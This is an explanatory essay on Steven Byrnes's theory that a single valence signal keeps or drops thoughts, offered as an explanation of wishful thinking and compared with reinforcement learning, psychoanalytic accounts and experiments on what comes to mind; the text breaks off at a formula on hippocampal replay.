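# Valence-guided thought selection as an explanation of wishful thinking

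## Wishful thinking and the learning theory behind the proposal

Wishful thinking means believing something, or believing it more strongly, because it would be nice if it were true. Psychologists have offered explanations of it for more than a century. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, presented one of the more recent ones in a series of blog posts in December 2023. Byrnes proposes that the brain scores each thought as it comes up, using a signal he calls valence, then keeps the thoughts that score well and discards those that score badly. The score tracks how motivating a thought is and depends only indirectly on whether it is true. If thinking works this way, appealing thoughts start with an advantage, and wishful thinking is a by-product of the mechanism people use to make plans.

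True beliefs help with getting almost anything. An animal that wants food, for example, does better if it knows where the food is. A brain that learns from reward ought therefore to end up with true beliefs, so the proposal has to explain why it would favour pleasant falsehoods.

Wishful thinking usually fails to change what people believe. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, asks readers to imagine spending all day opening a wallet, expecting each time to find it overflowing with cash. Nobody does this. Most people would enjoy believing that their wallet was full, but one look inside settles the matter. Byrnes concludes that brains have effective ways of suppressing wishful thinking, though not of eliminating it. An explanation therefore has to cover both cases like the wallet, where wishful thinking fails, and cases where it succeeds. The idea that desires directly become beliefs doesn't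 explain the wallet.

### Fantasy, wishful thinking and their neighbours

People use "wishful thinking" to refer to several different things. One is fantasy, a pleasant imagined scene that the person does not take to be real. Someone on a bus might imagine winning the lottery and furnishing a new house, then go to work as usual, with their beliefs unchanged. In *Two Kinds of Thinking*, the psychoanalyst H. W. Frink used daydreaming as his most familiar example of thought that follows pleasure and pain. He distinguished it from reasoning and judgment, which must fit reality.

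Wishful thinking requires a belief. The same passenger starts thinking wishfully when she stops paying into her pension because this year's lottery ticket feels lucky.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by any wish about the conclusion, and wishful thinking is one kind of it. The conclusion need not be cheerful, because people sometimes want to fail, and that wish can steer their reasoning as readily as any other. A man who does not want his relatives to stay for the holidays may persuade himself that he is a hopeless cook. Byrnes gives the example of a small child who makes a dramatic show of being unable to do an easy task, because an adult has asked the child to do it without help and the child wants to prove the request unreasonable.

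Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, a driver who thinks that cyclists ignore red lights notices every cyclist who does and forgets the rest. The definition doesn't involve a wish, but Byrnes's theory adds one by claiming that the thought of doubting one's own view is often unappealing. Doubt may mean losing friends' respect, doing a lot of work, or facing the unpleasantness of having been wrong. One could accept his account of wishful thinking and still suspect that the driver has no stake in the matter.

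The difference between fantasy and belief matters because a rule that keeps appealing thoughts easily explains a daydream on the bus, but does not yet explain why someone would believe their finances will be fine and neglect their pension.

### Learning from reward

Byrnes builds his explanation on reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn what to do from a signal of how well things are going. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, describe the field as a common hub for psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. It has few basic parts, and Byrnes (2023), in the *Introduction* to his valence series, uses the example of a toy ball to explain several of them. The same example can explain the rest.

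Suppose a child buys a ball, hoping it will bounce. The child already expects the toy shop to sell balls and a falling ball to come back up. These expectations belong to the world-model, a learned model that predicts upcoming sensory input. The child drops the ball and it lands with a thud. This prediction error changes the model, so the child expects a thud the next time this ball falls. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the sensory data provide the correct answer without a teacher. The model then guides decisions, so a child who still wants a bouncing ball will buy a different one.

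Reward signals how well things are going. In the brain, it comes partly from innate circuits that respond to things like pain and food. If a child drops a ball on a bare foot to see what happens, it hurts, and the child probably won't repeat the experiment. Repeating it will also seem like a bad idea from then on.

Reward alone comes too late to guide much of what people do. A child's walk to the toy shop may be dull, and any fun comes afterwards. The child goes because of a learned prediction of future reward, which researchers call the value function. It makes the thought of the walk attractive because the walk leads to a ball. The value function is also called the critic because it assesses whether something is a good or bad idea based on past rewards. The actor selects what to do. In actor-critic learning, the critic's assessments train the actor, so that over time the child does more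 of what the critic rates highly.

The critic learns from surprises. The child expected a lot of fun from the ball and got very little. That shortfall is a reward prediction error, and it lowers the value attached to buying that sort of ball. If the ball had bounced exactly as well as the child expected, there would have been no error and the critic would have learned nothing, however much fun the child was having. An error can also occur before a reward arrives or fails to arrive. When the child rounds the corner and sees that the shop is shut, the child's expectation of fun drops immediately. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward prediction errors.

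In a comment on his essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) suggests that the brain assigns credit or blame to thoughts mainly by adjusting the value of whatever became active in the world-model about half a second earlier. Perhaps, to a lesser extent, it also adjusts the value of anything else the person was thinking about. He says he is not sure of the details.

The thud changes the world-model because the ball did not bounce, and it changes the critic because buying the ball turned out worse than expected. The child's disappointment contributes only to the change in the critic. However badly the child wants a ball that bounces, that desire does not push the world-model towards predicting a bounce. Byrnes explains the wallet example in the same way. Someone who looks inside sees no cash, and their world-model incorporates that fact whether or not they like it.

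In the essay, Byrnes illustrates what would go wrong if reward trained everything. He imagines a human brain redesigned so that whenever something very bad happens, every connection changes to make that thing less likely in similar situations. Ned, who has this brain, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes, and sees a huge spider running towards him. He becomes less keen on camping in the outback, which is reasonable. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. These last two changes would spare him some fright but would not protect him from spiders. Byrnes takes his description of the remedy from Abram Demski, who divides an actor-critic system into an "instrumental" part, which reward trains, and an "epistemic" part, which reward must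 not train.

Wishful thinking is hard to explain if prediction alone trains beliefs and reward trains only choices. Byrnes replies that looking, reading and paying attention are themselves choices, so reward helps select the evidence from which the world-model learns.

Byrnes concedes that it is "somewhat controversial" to say that the brain runs reinforcement learning with a world-model, though he thinks it shouldn't be. He does not claim that the brain matches any published algorithm. His earlier post, *Big picture of motivation, decision-making, and RL* (2022), warns that it states his own beliefs and not a consensus among neuroscientists. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls his wider theory of the brain "far from validated in its details". His explanation of wishful thinking depends on a narrower claim, that a single signal determines whether each passing thought is kept or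 discarded. This claim needs its own evidence, because one can doubt it while accepting the general picture that the toy ball makes look nearly undeniable, in which people have expectations, revise them, and avoid what hurt them last time.

### From Freud to the valence series

The suspicion that people think what they like to think is much older than reinforcement learning. Freud (1911), in *Formulations on the Two Principles of Mental Functioning*, distinguished a pleasure principle, by which the mind seeks pleasure and avoids pain, from a reality principle, by which it takes account of how things are. The mind needs the second because the shortest routes to pleasure ignore reality and so are liable to fail, as when a hungry person imagines a meal. The psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann, in *Notes on the Reality Principle*, still considered Freud's paper the best point of departure for the subject,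 and remarked that it deals specifically with thinking, attention, judgment and action. Freud's contribution was to propose that these two opposed principles govern the same mind. They do not explain, however, how a particular person comes to avoid a particular thought.

John Dollard and Neal Miller tried to fill that gap in *Personality and Psychotherapy* (1950), which treated repression as a habit learned like any other. Their scheme, as the OER Commons textbook *Personality Theory* presents it, consists of a drive, a cue, a response and a reward. Relief can be the reward. When scratching an insect bite stops the itch for a while, the relief makes scratching more likely next time. Similarly, when a person stops thinking a thought that arouses fear, the fear subsides, and the relief strengthens the habit of stopping. Dollard and Miller also listed "stupidity" among the common signs of psychiatric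 patients, alongside misery and neurotic symptoms, and blamed it on repression. Their theory thus already held that reward can shape thinking in ways that impair understanding.

*The unified theory of repression*, by the psychologist Matthew Erdelyi (2006), describes a case of such avoidance. A young man, B., sought therapy five years after his brother's death. He had been unable to face the funeral, and he told acquaintances who asked that his brother was alive. He avoided thinking about the death, and said that he now remembered his brother only "like smoke". By the fourth session he was thinking about his brother more and remembering more. This is one patient's account of himself, and nobody measured his memory independently. The psychologist David Holmes had suggested abandoning the concept of repression because laboratory studies had failed to confirm it. Erdelyi answers that Holmes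 required the process to be unconscious, a requirement Erdelyi traces to Anna Freud rather than Sigmund Freud, and that deliberate not-thinking is hardly in dispute. Deliberate avoidance is enough for Dollard and Miller's purposes. But B. never came to believe his own lie that his brother was alive, so learned avoidance can leave a person ignorant or vague without giving him a false belief.

Seventy years later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) addressed belief directly in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. He distinguished the parts of the brain that control behaviour, which reward improves, from the parts that work out what is true, which reward would corrupt. Using a lion and an overdue tax return as examples, he argued that motivated reasoning happens when the brain handles questions of fact in parts that reward can partly train. He speculated that politics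 and taxes may be so novel that the brain assigns them to its different parts more or less at random, or that evolution may have selected for this arrangement. Alexander got the idea from a dialogue between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, and he credited Roko Mijic with the term "ugh field" for the dread that keeps people from looking at their finances. Once he had seen the explanation, it seemed to him almost tautological. Byrnes had published the story of Ned and the spider the year before.

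The valence series followed in December 2023, with the post on beliefs dated the 11th. There is little evidence that Byrnes drew directly on Freud, and he wrote in his 2022 post that he makes minimal effort to connect his hypotheses to other people's. One thing the series adds to earlier accounts is breadth. Dollard and Miller's account of repression explains flight from a painful thought, whereas in Byrnes's account the same signal discards unappealing thoughts and keeps appealing ones, whether the person is planning a trip to the toy shop or furnishing an imaginary house.

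Byrnes also changes where the fault lies. Alexander's explanation requires reward-trained parts of the brain to handle some questions of fact. In Byrnes's version, the world-model can work correctly, learning only from prediction errors, and a person's beliefs may still drift towards the agreeable because the person has been choosing what to look at. If Alexander is right, the topics most open to wishful thinking are those that happen to involve reward-trained parts of the brain, and nobody can yet say in advance which topics those are. If Byrnes is right, they should be the topics on which people have the most freedom to pick their evidence, which would exclude a topic like the contents of one's own wallet.

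## How valence keeps or drops a thought

Someone in a stuffy room thinks of opening the window. She may get up and open it, or the idea may pass and she starts thinking about lunch. Byrnes begins the *Introduction* to his series with a similar example. In his account, valence determines whether she keeps the thought or drops it.

### One cycle of thought

The cycle begins when the world-model supplies a candidate thought. Byrnes defines a thought as everything a person has in mind at a given moment, including what she sees, remembers and plans to do, and which features of the situation she is attending to. The thought of opening the window, for example, might include the stale air, the stiff latch and the traffic outside.

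Other circuits then assign the thought a valence, which Byrnes treats as a single number. Innate circuits contribute to it directly, and the value function adds a prediction learned from experience, as with the child's dull walk to the toy shop. Byrnes thinks the balance between the two varies. When a thirsty person feels water on her tongue, the innate response can largely determine the valence. When she does a sum in her head, the valence comes almost entirely from the learned prediction, because innate circuits have little to respond to. Thinking about next year's finances is probably closer to doing the sum.

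A strongly positive valence keeps a thought active and strengthens it. If the thought includes a movement the person could make now, she will probably make it. If the thought is one step in a sequence, such as a line of a song, the next step tends to follow. A strongly negative valence gets rid of the thought, and the world-model supplies a new one, partly at random. Over time, the brain learns to stop producing the thoughts it keeps discarding.

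Byrnes thinks the brain tries to replace the bad parts of a thought while keeping the good ones, although the parts constrain one another. The woman in the stuffy room might keep the idea of fresh air but think of opening the back door instead of the window. If she opens the window, she cannot remove the traffic noise from the street, but she can stop thinking about the noise.

Byrnes attaches valence to thoughts rather than activities. A man with mixed feelings about the gym finds it appealing when he thinks of keeping his New Year's resolution and unappealing when he thinks of a cold, smelly room. Whether he goes depends on which of these thoughts he has and how strongly each attracts or repels him.

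Byrnes calls valence a "final common pathway", a phrase he borrows from descriptions of the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Many parts of the brain influence those cells, but the muscles respond only to the cells. Similarly, he allows that systems all over the brain may help calculate valence, and claims only that they produce one final signal, which real neurons carry. Brain research would have to determine whether such neurons exist.

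Byrnes compares the rule to the way some bacteria move. A bacterium swims straight for a while, called a run, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Because it runs for longer when conditions are improving, it drifts towards food without a map of where the food is. Positive valence corresponds to the run, in that the person carries on with what she is doing and planning, and negative valence corresponds to the tumble. Byrnes guesses that this is more than an analogy, and that the human signal descends from one that steered tiny worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

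Negative valence ends a person's current thought but doesn't point her towards a better one, just as a tumble doesn't point a bacterium towards food. An important difference for wishful thinking is that a person's valence responds to imagined situations as well as real ones. She can raise it by thinking of a better place while staying where she is, whereas a bacterium can improve its situation only by swimming somewhere better.

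### Wanting without enjoying

Many writers, including Carruthers in *On Valence*, use "valence" to mean how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, but Byrnes does not. Suppose someone is cold and her sweater is upstairs. Climbing the stairs isn't pleasant, but she keeps the thought of fetching the sweater and acts on it, so the thought has positive valence by Byrnes's definition. Its appeal comes from the expected warmth, which is part of the same thought. People call the appeal pleasure only when it comes from what is happening now, as it does during a massage.

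A thought with negative valence need not feel bad. A student simplifying an equation wonders whether to subtract 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and tries something else. In Byrnes's terms, the idea has negative valence, but it doesn't distress the student. Byrnes reserves "aversive" mostly for thoughts that combine negative valence with bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat.

Some philosophical theories of pleasantness resemble the keep-or-drop rule. In *Valence*, Barlassina (2021) summarises a theory he developed with Max Khan Hayward, that a mental state feels good because it issues the command "More of me!" and bad because it issues the command "Less of me!" Carruthers argues against treating valence as a command, and holds that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism. Byrnes's signal has features of both, since it estimates how good a thought is and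 also keeps the thought going. But Byrnes is explaining why thoughts persist, whereas Barlassina is explaining why mental states feel good. These need separate explanations, because the thought of climbing to fetch the sweater can persist even though the climb isn't pleasant.

The rule therefore favours thoughts that motivate, and people enjoy only some of these. A man may spend a miserable evening composing replies to a rude letter because he keeps returning to the prospect of proving the writer wrong. "Pleasant" is a convenient shorthand for the thoughts the brain keeps, but taken literally it implies that he would stop thinking about the letter.

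### Feelings inside an imagined scene

A further complication is that people can imagine feelings as well as sights. Byrnes asks readers to picture a purple tree outside the window. The brain then represents purple leaves that the eyes are not seeing. It can also represent how the person would feel on seeing the tree, including an imagined valence.

A feeling someone imagines can differ greatly from what they feel while imagining it. Someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry" while picturing an insult may flush slightly and half-clench his hands. He is imagining fury while feeling mild annoyance. Similarly, a person can imagine being unmotivated while feeling motivated. On Sunday evening, a woman plans to go running at six the next morning. The plan appeals to her, so its real valence is positive. If she pictures the alarm going off, she may also predict that she won't want to get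 up. That predicted reluctance is an imagined negative valence.

Only a thought's real valence determines whether it is kept or dropped. If the plan's real valence turned negative, the woman would stop planning the run and think about something else. The imagined reluctance can still affect the outcome because it is part of the thought and contributes to its real valence. Picturing the alarm makes the plan less attractive. On Byrnes's account, she therefore has a reason not to picture the alarm, and to go to bed more confident about the run than her past Mondays warrant.

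Byrnes proposes that people come to imagine valence because the world-model receives a copy of the real signal, alongside sights and sounds, and learns to predict it in the same way. Gunnar_Zarncke, commenting on Byrnes's post on beliefs, doubted that the brain needs this copy. The keep-or-drop rule does not depend on the copy, because the copy cannot discard anything.

### Adding up the parts

To work out what the rule predicts in a particular case, one has to know how a thought with good and bad parts gets its overall valence. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, suggests that the parts roughly add up. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed depends on how one feels about that bear, about teddy bears in general, about fuzzy things, and so on. As a formula:

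V ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here V is the valence of the whole thought, each v is the valence of one part, and each w is a weight that depends on how the person is thinking about it, including what she is paying attention to. Byrnes describes the result as both additive and a kind of weighted average. A weighted sum and a weighted average differ in size, but they have the same sign as long as the weights are positive, and the sign determines whether the thought is kept or dropped.

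He applies this to a person who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it. The person holds on to the end of a plan, "and then the coconut is open", and searches for a beginning that would lead there. If we set every weight to 1 and use invented numbers, the open coconut might contribute +5 and the effort of thinking −2. The total is +3, so the person keeps searching. They consider biting through the shell, but this doesn't fit what they know about teeth, so they replace that part of the thought and keep the goal. Then they think of a rock. The appeal of the goal has kept them searching through several failed ideas, but it hasn't made biting seem any more likely to work.

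A designer who asks herself how her own widget might fail has to keep a different ending in mind, "and then the widget fails", while she looks for a story that leads to it. Failure would be embarrassing and would mean a lot of extra work, so it is worth −5. The effort of thinking is again worth −2. The total is −7, so she drops the question or gives up at the first excuse. She may be as good at searching as the coconut eater, but what she would be searching for repels her.

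*Valence & Beliefs* offers two remedies. One is to make being wrong less unpleasant, for example by tying less of one's identity to the plan. The other is to attach positive valence to the habit of testing one's plans. If the designer takes pride in being someone who looks for flaws, and this pride adds +8, the total becomes −5 − 2 + 8 = +1, and she carries on.

The arithmetic has some consequences that Byrnes does not spell out. If pride were worth +6, the total would still be −1, so a designer could come to care considerably more about testing her plans with little visible change in what she does. It also would not be enough for her to stop minding failure. If failure were worth 0, the effort would still leave the total at −2. A person needs some positive reason to look for flaws. Organisations sometimes provide one by appointing a "red team", a separate group whose job is to find what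 is wrong with a plan. Because a failure of the plan counts as success for this group, it might be worth +5 to them. If the effort still costs −2, their total is +3, the same as for the man with the coconut.

Additivity has difficulty explaining why people like thoughts about bad things ending. A commuter who hates roadworks is glad to think that they will finish on Friday. The roadworks are part of that thought and should lower its valence, yet the more she hates them, the more she likes the thought. Byrnes raised this kind of objection himself. In 2023 he answered that concepts can be more complex than his examples suggest, so that an enemy "as the subject of my righteous indignation" can have positive valence when the enemy alone has negative valence. He declined to go into detail, partly because he did not know the details and partly because he thought they would help people build artificial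 general intelligence. But if any awkward combination can count as a new concept with its own valence, additivity is compatible with every case and so cannot predict which thoughts people will like.

Byrnes rewrote the passage in June 2026. He now applies additivity to the learned prediction of valence and allows innate circuits to override it, which is how he explains why people enjoy an enemy's defeat. He also suggests that someone who thinks about avoiding traffic mostly pictures clear roads. The revision is more specific, though he says he has not sorted out all the details. He has also said that a weaker version of additivity would be enough for his account of brainstorming. The coconut and widget cases require only that searching for a goal is usually more appealing when the goal is appealing and less appealing when it is repellent.

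Even this weaker assumption leaves a problem, because people can describe one task in several ways. Byrnes points out that someone who cannot bear to think about enemies winning a war may be happy to think about how to defeat them. The designer could likewise ask how to make her widget reliable instead of how it will fail. She would look for many of the same flaws, but with an appealing outcome in mind. Making a prediction from the rule therefore requires knowing which description she is using.

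### Worry and wanting to fail

A mother whose teenage son has not come home by curfew may spend hours imagining that he has been hurt, arrested, or murdered. She finds every one of these thoughts horrible, so the keep-or-drop rule implies that she should soon be thinking about something else.

Byrnes attributes anxious rumination, such as the mother's worry about her son, to involuntary attention. He concedes that it is a counterexample to his claim that an appealing goal drives brainstorming. He allows that a parent might occasionally secretly want the child to be in danger, for instance one who had argued against letting the child go out and would like to be proved right, but he rejects this as the usual explanation.

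He defines attention as voluntary when the brain's main reinforcement learning system directs it through valence, and as involuntary when anything else directs it. His simplest example of involuntary attention is an itching arm. He thinks the itch signal reaches the brainstem and from there acts directly on the brain's attention pathways, without any need for motivation. The person then finds it nearly impossible to think about anything but the itch. She may discard one thought about it, but the next will be about the itch too. If attention narrows far enough, the same thought may keep coming back.

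Byrnes suggests that anxiety holds the mother's attention in a similar way. Valence removes the thought of the arrest, and the thought of the murder replaces it because it also fits the feeling of anxiety. In an April 2026 refinement, he compares the process to the reflex that makes people turn towards a loud noise. Anxiety repeatedly pulls attention back to itself, perhaps several times a second when it is intense. On this account, the keep-or-drop rule still operates during rumination, but all the available thoughts are bad.

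The itch example supports this exception, since people plainly attend to itches without wanting to. The anxiety example is weaker, because the main evidence that the attention is involuntary is that unwelcome thoughts persist, which is what Byrnes needs to explain. His account does allow an independent test. If anxiety sustains the mother's thoughts, they should fade when her body calms down, even if she still has no news of her son. Unwelcome thoughts should also rarely persist in calm people. A song stuck in the head of someone who dislikes it seems to be a counterexample. Byrnes could reply that the tune has slight appeal, or that another involuntary process keeps it in mind, but he would need evidence for either reply.

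The more common worry is, the more this exception weakens Byrnes's account. A commenter called StartAtTheEnd told him that the account focuses too much on positive goals, and that the brain is mainly geared towards preventing bad things. The commenter reported constantly imagining what could go wrong, and thought rumination belonged at the centre of the model. Introspection by one self-described neurotic cannot show how most people think. But if people spend much of their time worrying, valence has less control over what they think about than the coconut example suggests, and one would expect anxious people to notice flaws in their plans that others miss. Byrnes thinks anxious rumination does help some people in this way, although he does not recommend it.

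"Wanting to fail" gives the theory a different kind of flexibility. A child who makes a show of being unable to do an easy task finds failure appealing, so the rule predicts that reasons for failing will come easily to mind. This reverses the usual prediction. The reversal is reasonable when there is separate evidence of what the child wants, such as whether the child manages the task when no adult is watching. But Byrnes warns that adults hide such wishes better than children do, including from themselves. He also counts attention as voluntary when it follows a desire that the person wishes not to have. A person's sincere denial therefore doesn't rule out a hidden wish.

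### Whether anything could count against the rule

Together, these moves can explain almost any case after the fact. A thought that persists although it seems unappealing may depict something the person secretly wants, or involuntary attention may be holding it in place. An appealing thought that disappears may have had an unappealing part that nobody noticed. Byrnes used these explanations with some restraint. He could have attributed a secret wish to the anxious mother, but he admitted a counterexample instead. Still, he chose between explanations by judging which was more plausible, and another theorist could judge differently.

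He also says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If a reader remembers doing something that felt purely unappealing, he replies that some aspect of it must have appealed to them, such as getting it over with, morbid curiosity, or something hard to put into words. No behaviour could contradict the claim if he defends it this way.

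Beyond the tautology, Byrnes also claims that the brain has a signal with the properties he describes. He accepts that a critic may deny this, and he could be wrong about it. For example, the brain might use one process to decide whether to act on a plan and another to decide whether to keep imagining a scene. People would still do what they were motivated to do, but valence in Byrnes's sense would not exist.

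Researchers could also test the rule by estimating valence before they see which thoughts survive. The *Introduction* gives no procedure for this beyond noticing how motivating a thought feels, but an experiment could use money. Suppose designers have already sent their work to the factory, so finding a flaw can no longer save it. An experimenter asks each designer how much they would pay for the design to succeed and how much they would charge for an hour of dull checking. The designers then list reasons the design might fail, stopping whenever they like. If they are calm and gain nothing by being thorough, those with the most at stake should tend to stop soonest. Paying them for each flaw should keep them going longer, and those with more at stake should need a larger payment. If the designers with the most to lose searched as long as those who did not care, that would count against Byrnes's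 account. One such result might not be decisive, because he says he is leaving out many refinements of the mechanism, but a consistent pattern of them would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

A result in his favour would be less informative, because other theories of motivated reasoning also predict that people avoid looking for flaws in their own work. His claim about a single signal is more distinctive, and it would be seriously weakened if researchers could make people much less willing to act on appealing plans while leaving them just as inclined to dwell on appealing scenes.

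## Evidence that the brain selects thoughts by expected value

The evidence for Byrnes's keep-or-drop rule comes mostly from research on other questions, such as how people remember a digit for a few seconds or what they think of when someone mentions dinner. The rule requires that the brain have circuits that could select thoughts, and that thoughts with a higher expected value come to mind more often or stay there longer. This research bears on both requirements, but it does not test the stronger claim that a single signal determines what happens to every thought.

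### Circuits that could select thoughts

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to choose movements. On the standard account, the cortex prepares several movements at once and the basal ganglia hold them all back until selecting one. "Go" neurons release a particular movement, and "NoGo" neurons keep it in check. Dopamine trains both by signaling reward prediction errors. A burst of dopamine after a good surprise strengthens the Go connections that were just active, and a dip after a disappointment strengthens the NoGo connections.

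This circuit loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. Anatomists have traced similar loops through the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps people keep goals and facts in mind. In *Making Working Memory Work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed that these loops select what a person keeps in mind, much as the motor loops select movements.

Working memory has two conflicting jobs. It must hold a phone number while a colleague is talking, and drop it once the call connects. O'Reilly and Frank's model resolves this conflict with a gate. While the gate is closed, neurons in a patch of prefrontal cortex keep firing, which preserves the information they hold. A Go signal opens the gate, and new information replaces the old.

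They tested this with a computer model that learned a task called 1-2-AX, in which digits and letters appear one at a time. After a 1, the target is an X that follows an A, and after a 2, it is a Y that follows a B. The model therefore has to remember the latest digit while it keeps replacing the letters. It learned which symbols to store through rewards for correct responses, without being told, and its performance compared well with that of standard training methods.

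In O'Reilly and Frank's model, as in Byrnes's account, a learned prediction of reward determines what stays in mind. But their model has many gates, so it can replace the letter and keep the digit, whereas Byrnes assigns one number to the whole thought. Their model is also rewarded for remembering the digit correctly, so it learns to be accurate and gives no advantage to pleasant falsehoods. Selecting thoughts by expected reward produces wishful thinking only where something other than accuracy predicts the reward.

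Seth Herd and colleagues, including O'Reilly, extended the idea from remembering to planning in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (2021). In their model, one part of the cortex proposes a plan and other areas may predict its outcome. The basal ganglia then accept or reject the plan according to how well similar plans have paid off. If they reject it, the cycle repeats with another plan. This is very close to Byrnes's cycle of thought.

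The anatomical resemblance between the loops is fairly well established, and the simulations show that a circuit wired this way could learn to select plans and memories. But neither is a direct observation of a brain discarding a thought because of its low expected value. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (2021) extends the parallel with movement to the entire prefrontal cortex. Even if that is right, it explains plans better than daydreams, since someone on the bus who daydreams about furnishing an imaginary house isn't preparing to do anything. The philosopher Frederik Junker argues in his dissertation, *How We Think* (2025), that mechanisms that monitor, evaluate and regulate thoughts also guide mind-wandering. If so, a rule like Byrnes's could apply to daydreams too, though it would still be unclear whether the evaluation comes down to one number.

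### What comes to mind

Someone deciding what to cook knows many dishes but thinks of perhaps three. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied how those few come to mind. They asked 202 people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and, for one night, had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. The participants had thirty seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food they had thought of, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening.

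In the 185 responses the researchers analysed, people tended to think of foods they liked and then choose one they could eat. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, while 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below it. Of the final choices, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability, and general liking no longer gave a food any detectable advantage.

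Morris and colleagues explain this with two kinds of value. One is a "cached" value, a stored average of how good something has been in the past, which the brain can look up with almost no effort. The other is how good it would be tonight, which takes effort to work out. They simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions, in which evaluating an action takes 1 unit of time and performing one takes 25. In 1,025 units, an agent that evaluates every action can act only once, though it chooses perfectly, while an agent that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times but often chooses badly. Unless the two kinds of value agreed perfectly, the agents did best when they used cached values to select 2 to 12 candidates and evaluated only those.

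One weakness of the dinner experiment is that people eat what they like, so the foods may have come to mind because they were familiar. But in a follow-up with 105 people, how much people liked a food predicted whether it came to mind about three times as strongly as how often they ate it did. Another weakness is that people may know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, or may remember the liked ones more easily when they make the list.

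A more artificial task addressed the concern about the number of dishes. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the researchers stressed that the points no longer mattered. In three versions of this experiment, with about a thousand participants in all, months that had been worth more came to mind more often. The effects were small, and each was only narrowly statistically significant.

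The worst months came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, which is not what one might expect from Byrnes's rule. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half the participants learned that every month lost them points. In that half, Morris and colleagues found no significant effect of value on which months came to mind. The thought of losing twelve points is hardly repellent, so this doesn't show that people dwell on horrors. But the evidence that good options come to mind more often is better than the evidence that bad ones are pushed away, and Byrnes's rule requires both effects.

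People thought of good options even when those options were of no use. When asked for the dinner they would least want, they often thought of dishes they liked. They did this more than six times as often as they thought of something they disliked when looking for their favourite dinner.

These experiments all measure which thoughts come to mind, but Byrnes's rule is mainly about which thoughts stay there. His claim that the brain gradually stops producing thoughts it keeps discarding connects the two. If that claim is right, the thoughts that come to mind should partly reflect what the person valued in the past, and they do. The final choices also fit his account, because the thought of steak includes the sore gums. But they give less support to his account as an explanation of wishful thinking. The participants started with appealing candidates and still chose sensibly, because they had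 a clear standard to check them against.

Value can also influence thinking without the brain evaluating each thought. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the view that the brain compares options on a single scale, but allows for shortcuts. A shopper might learn that well-known brands are usually fine, and from then on pick the first one she recognises. Reward explains why she uses the shortcut, but she no longer estimates the value of each product.

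### Common things and good things

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked people about quantities without requiring them to make a choice. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for 20 of 40 everyday amounts, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For television, the estimated average was 3.38 hours and the estimated ideal was 1.63, while the first number to come to mind was 2.87. In 26 of the 40 cases, the first number fell between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as chance would produce.

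There were exceptions, such as the number of drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend. People put the average at 11.12 and the ideal at 6.63, but the number that came to mind was 15.64. A stereotype seems to have influenced that number more than either the average or the ideal did.

For a more controlled test, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed that week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy, others that too much of it was dangerous. Those who thought it dangerous came up with 34 minutes on average, and those who thought it healthy with 60. Leaving aside a small constant, the best description of the answers was a product:

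chance of coming to mind ∝ how common × how good

An amount's chance of coming to mind depends on how good it is multiplied by how common it is, so an amount that is twice as good as another but ten times rarer is a fifth as likely to come to mind. Adding the two factors instead of multiplying them fitted the answers much less well. In a smaller experiment, information about the altitude at which people flubbed, which had no bearing on whether flubbing was good, had less influence than information about health.

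Multiplying value by probability helps explain the wallet case, because a wallet overflowing with cash would be very good but is so rare that the product is close to zero. Daydreams are harder to explain, since people daydream about winning the lottery, which is even rarer. "Good" here also may not mean what Byrnes means by valence. People learned from the health grades what was advisable, and advisable things are often unappealing. Someone who loves television may first think of a modest two hours without wanting to stop there.

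Participants in the flubbing experiment also estimated the average amount they had seen. Although the amounts shown were the same, people put the average at about 41 minutes when flubbing was dangerous and 49 when it was healthy. This looks like a small, direct effect of goodness on a factual belief. But participants answered this question second and may have adjusted their estimate towards the number they had just given.

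In a 2024 conference paper, Kominsky and Knobe found a clearer separation in adults between what comes to mind and what they expect. They told children and adults whether longer or shorter versions of a made-up tool worked better. Children leaned towards the best tool both when they named the first one that came to mind and when they predicted which one a random draw would produce. Adults ignored how well the tools worked when they predicted the draw. So adults can think of a good option first without expecting to get it, at least when the question is this plain.

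Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes work by Tracey Mills suggesting that what comes to mind depends on more than how typical something is or how much people value it.

### Useful thoughts and pleasant thoughts

Some of the same findings would appear if the brain selected thoughts for their usefulness. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw set out such a theory in *Prioritized Memory Access Explains Planning and Hippocampal Replay* (2018). Replay is a pattern in the hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation. Some of its neurons fire when a rat is at a particular place. While the rat rests, they can fire again in rapid sequence, as though it were running a path in its head. Mattar and Daw propose that the brain replays whatever would most improve the animal's future choices:

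value of a replay = gain × need

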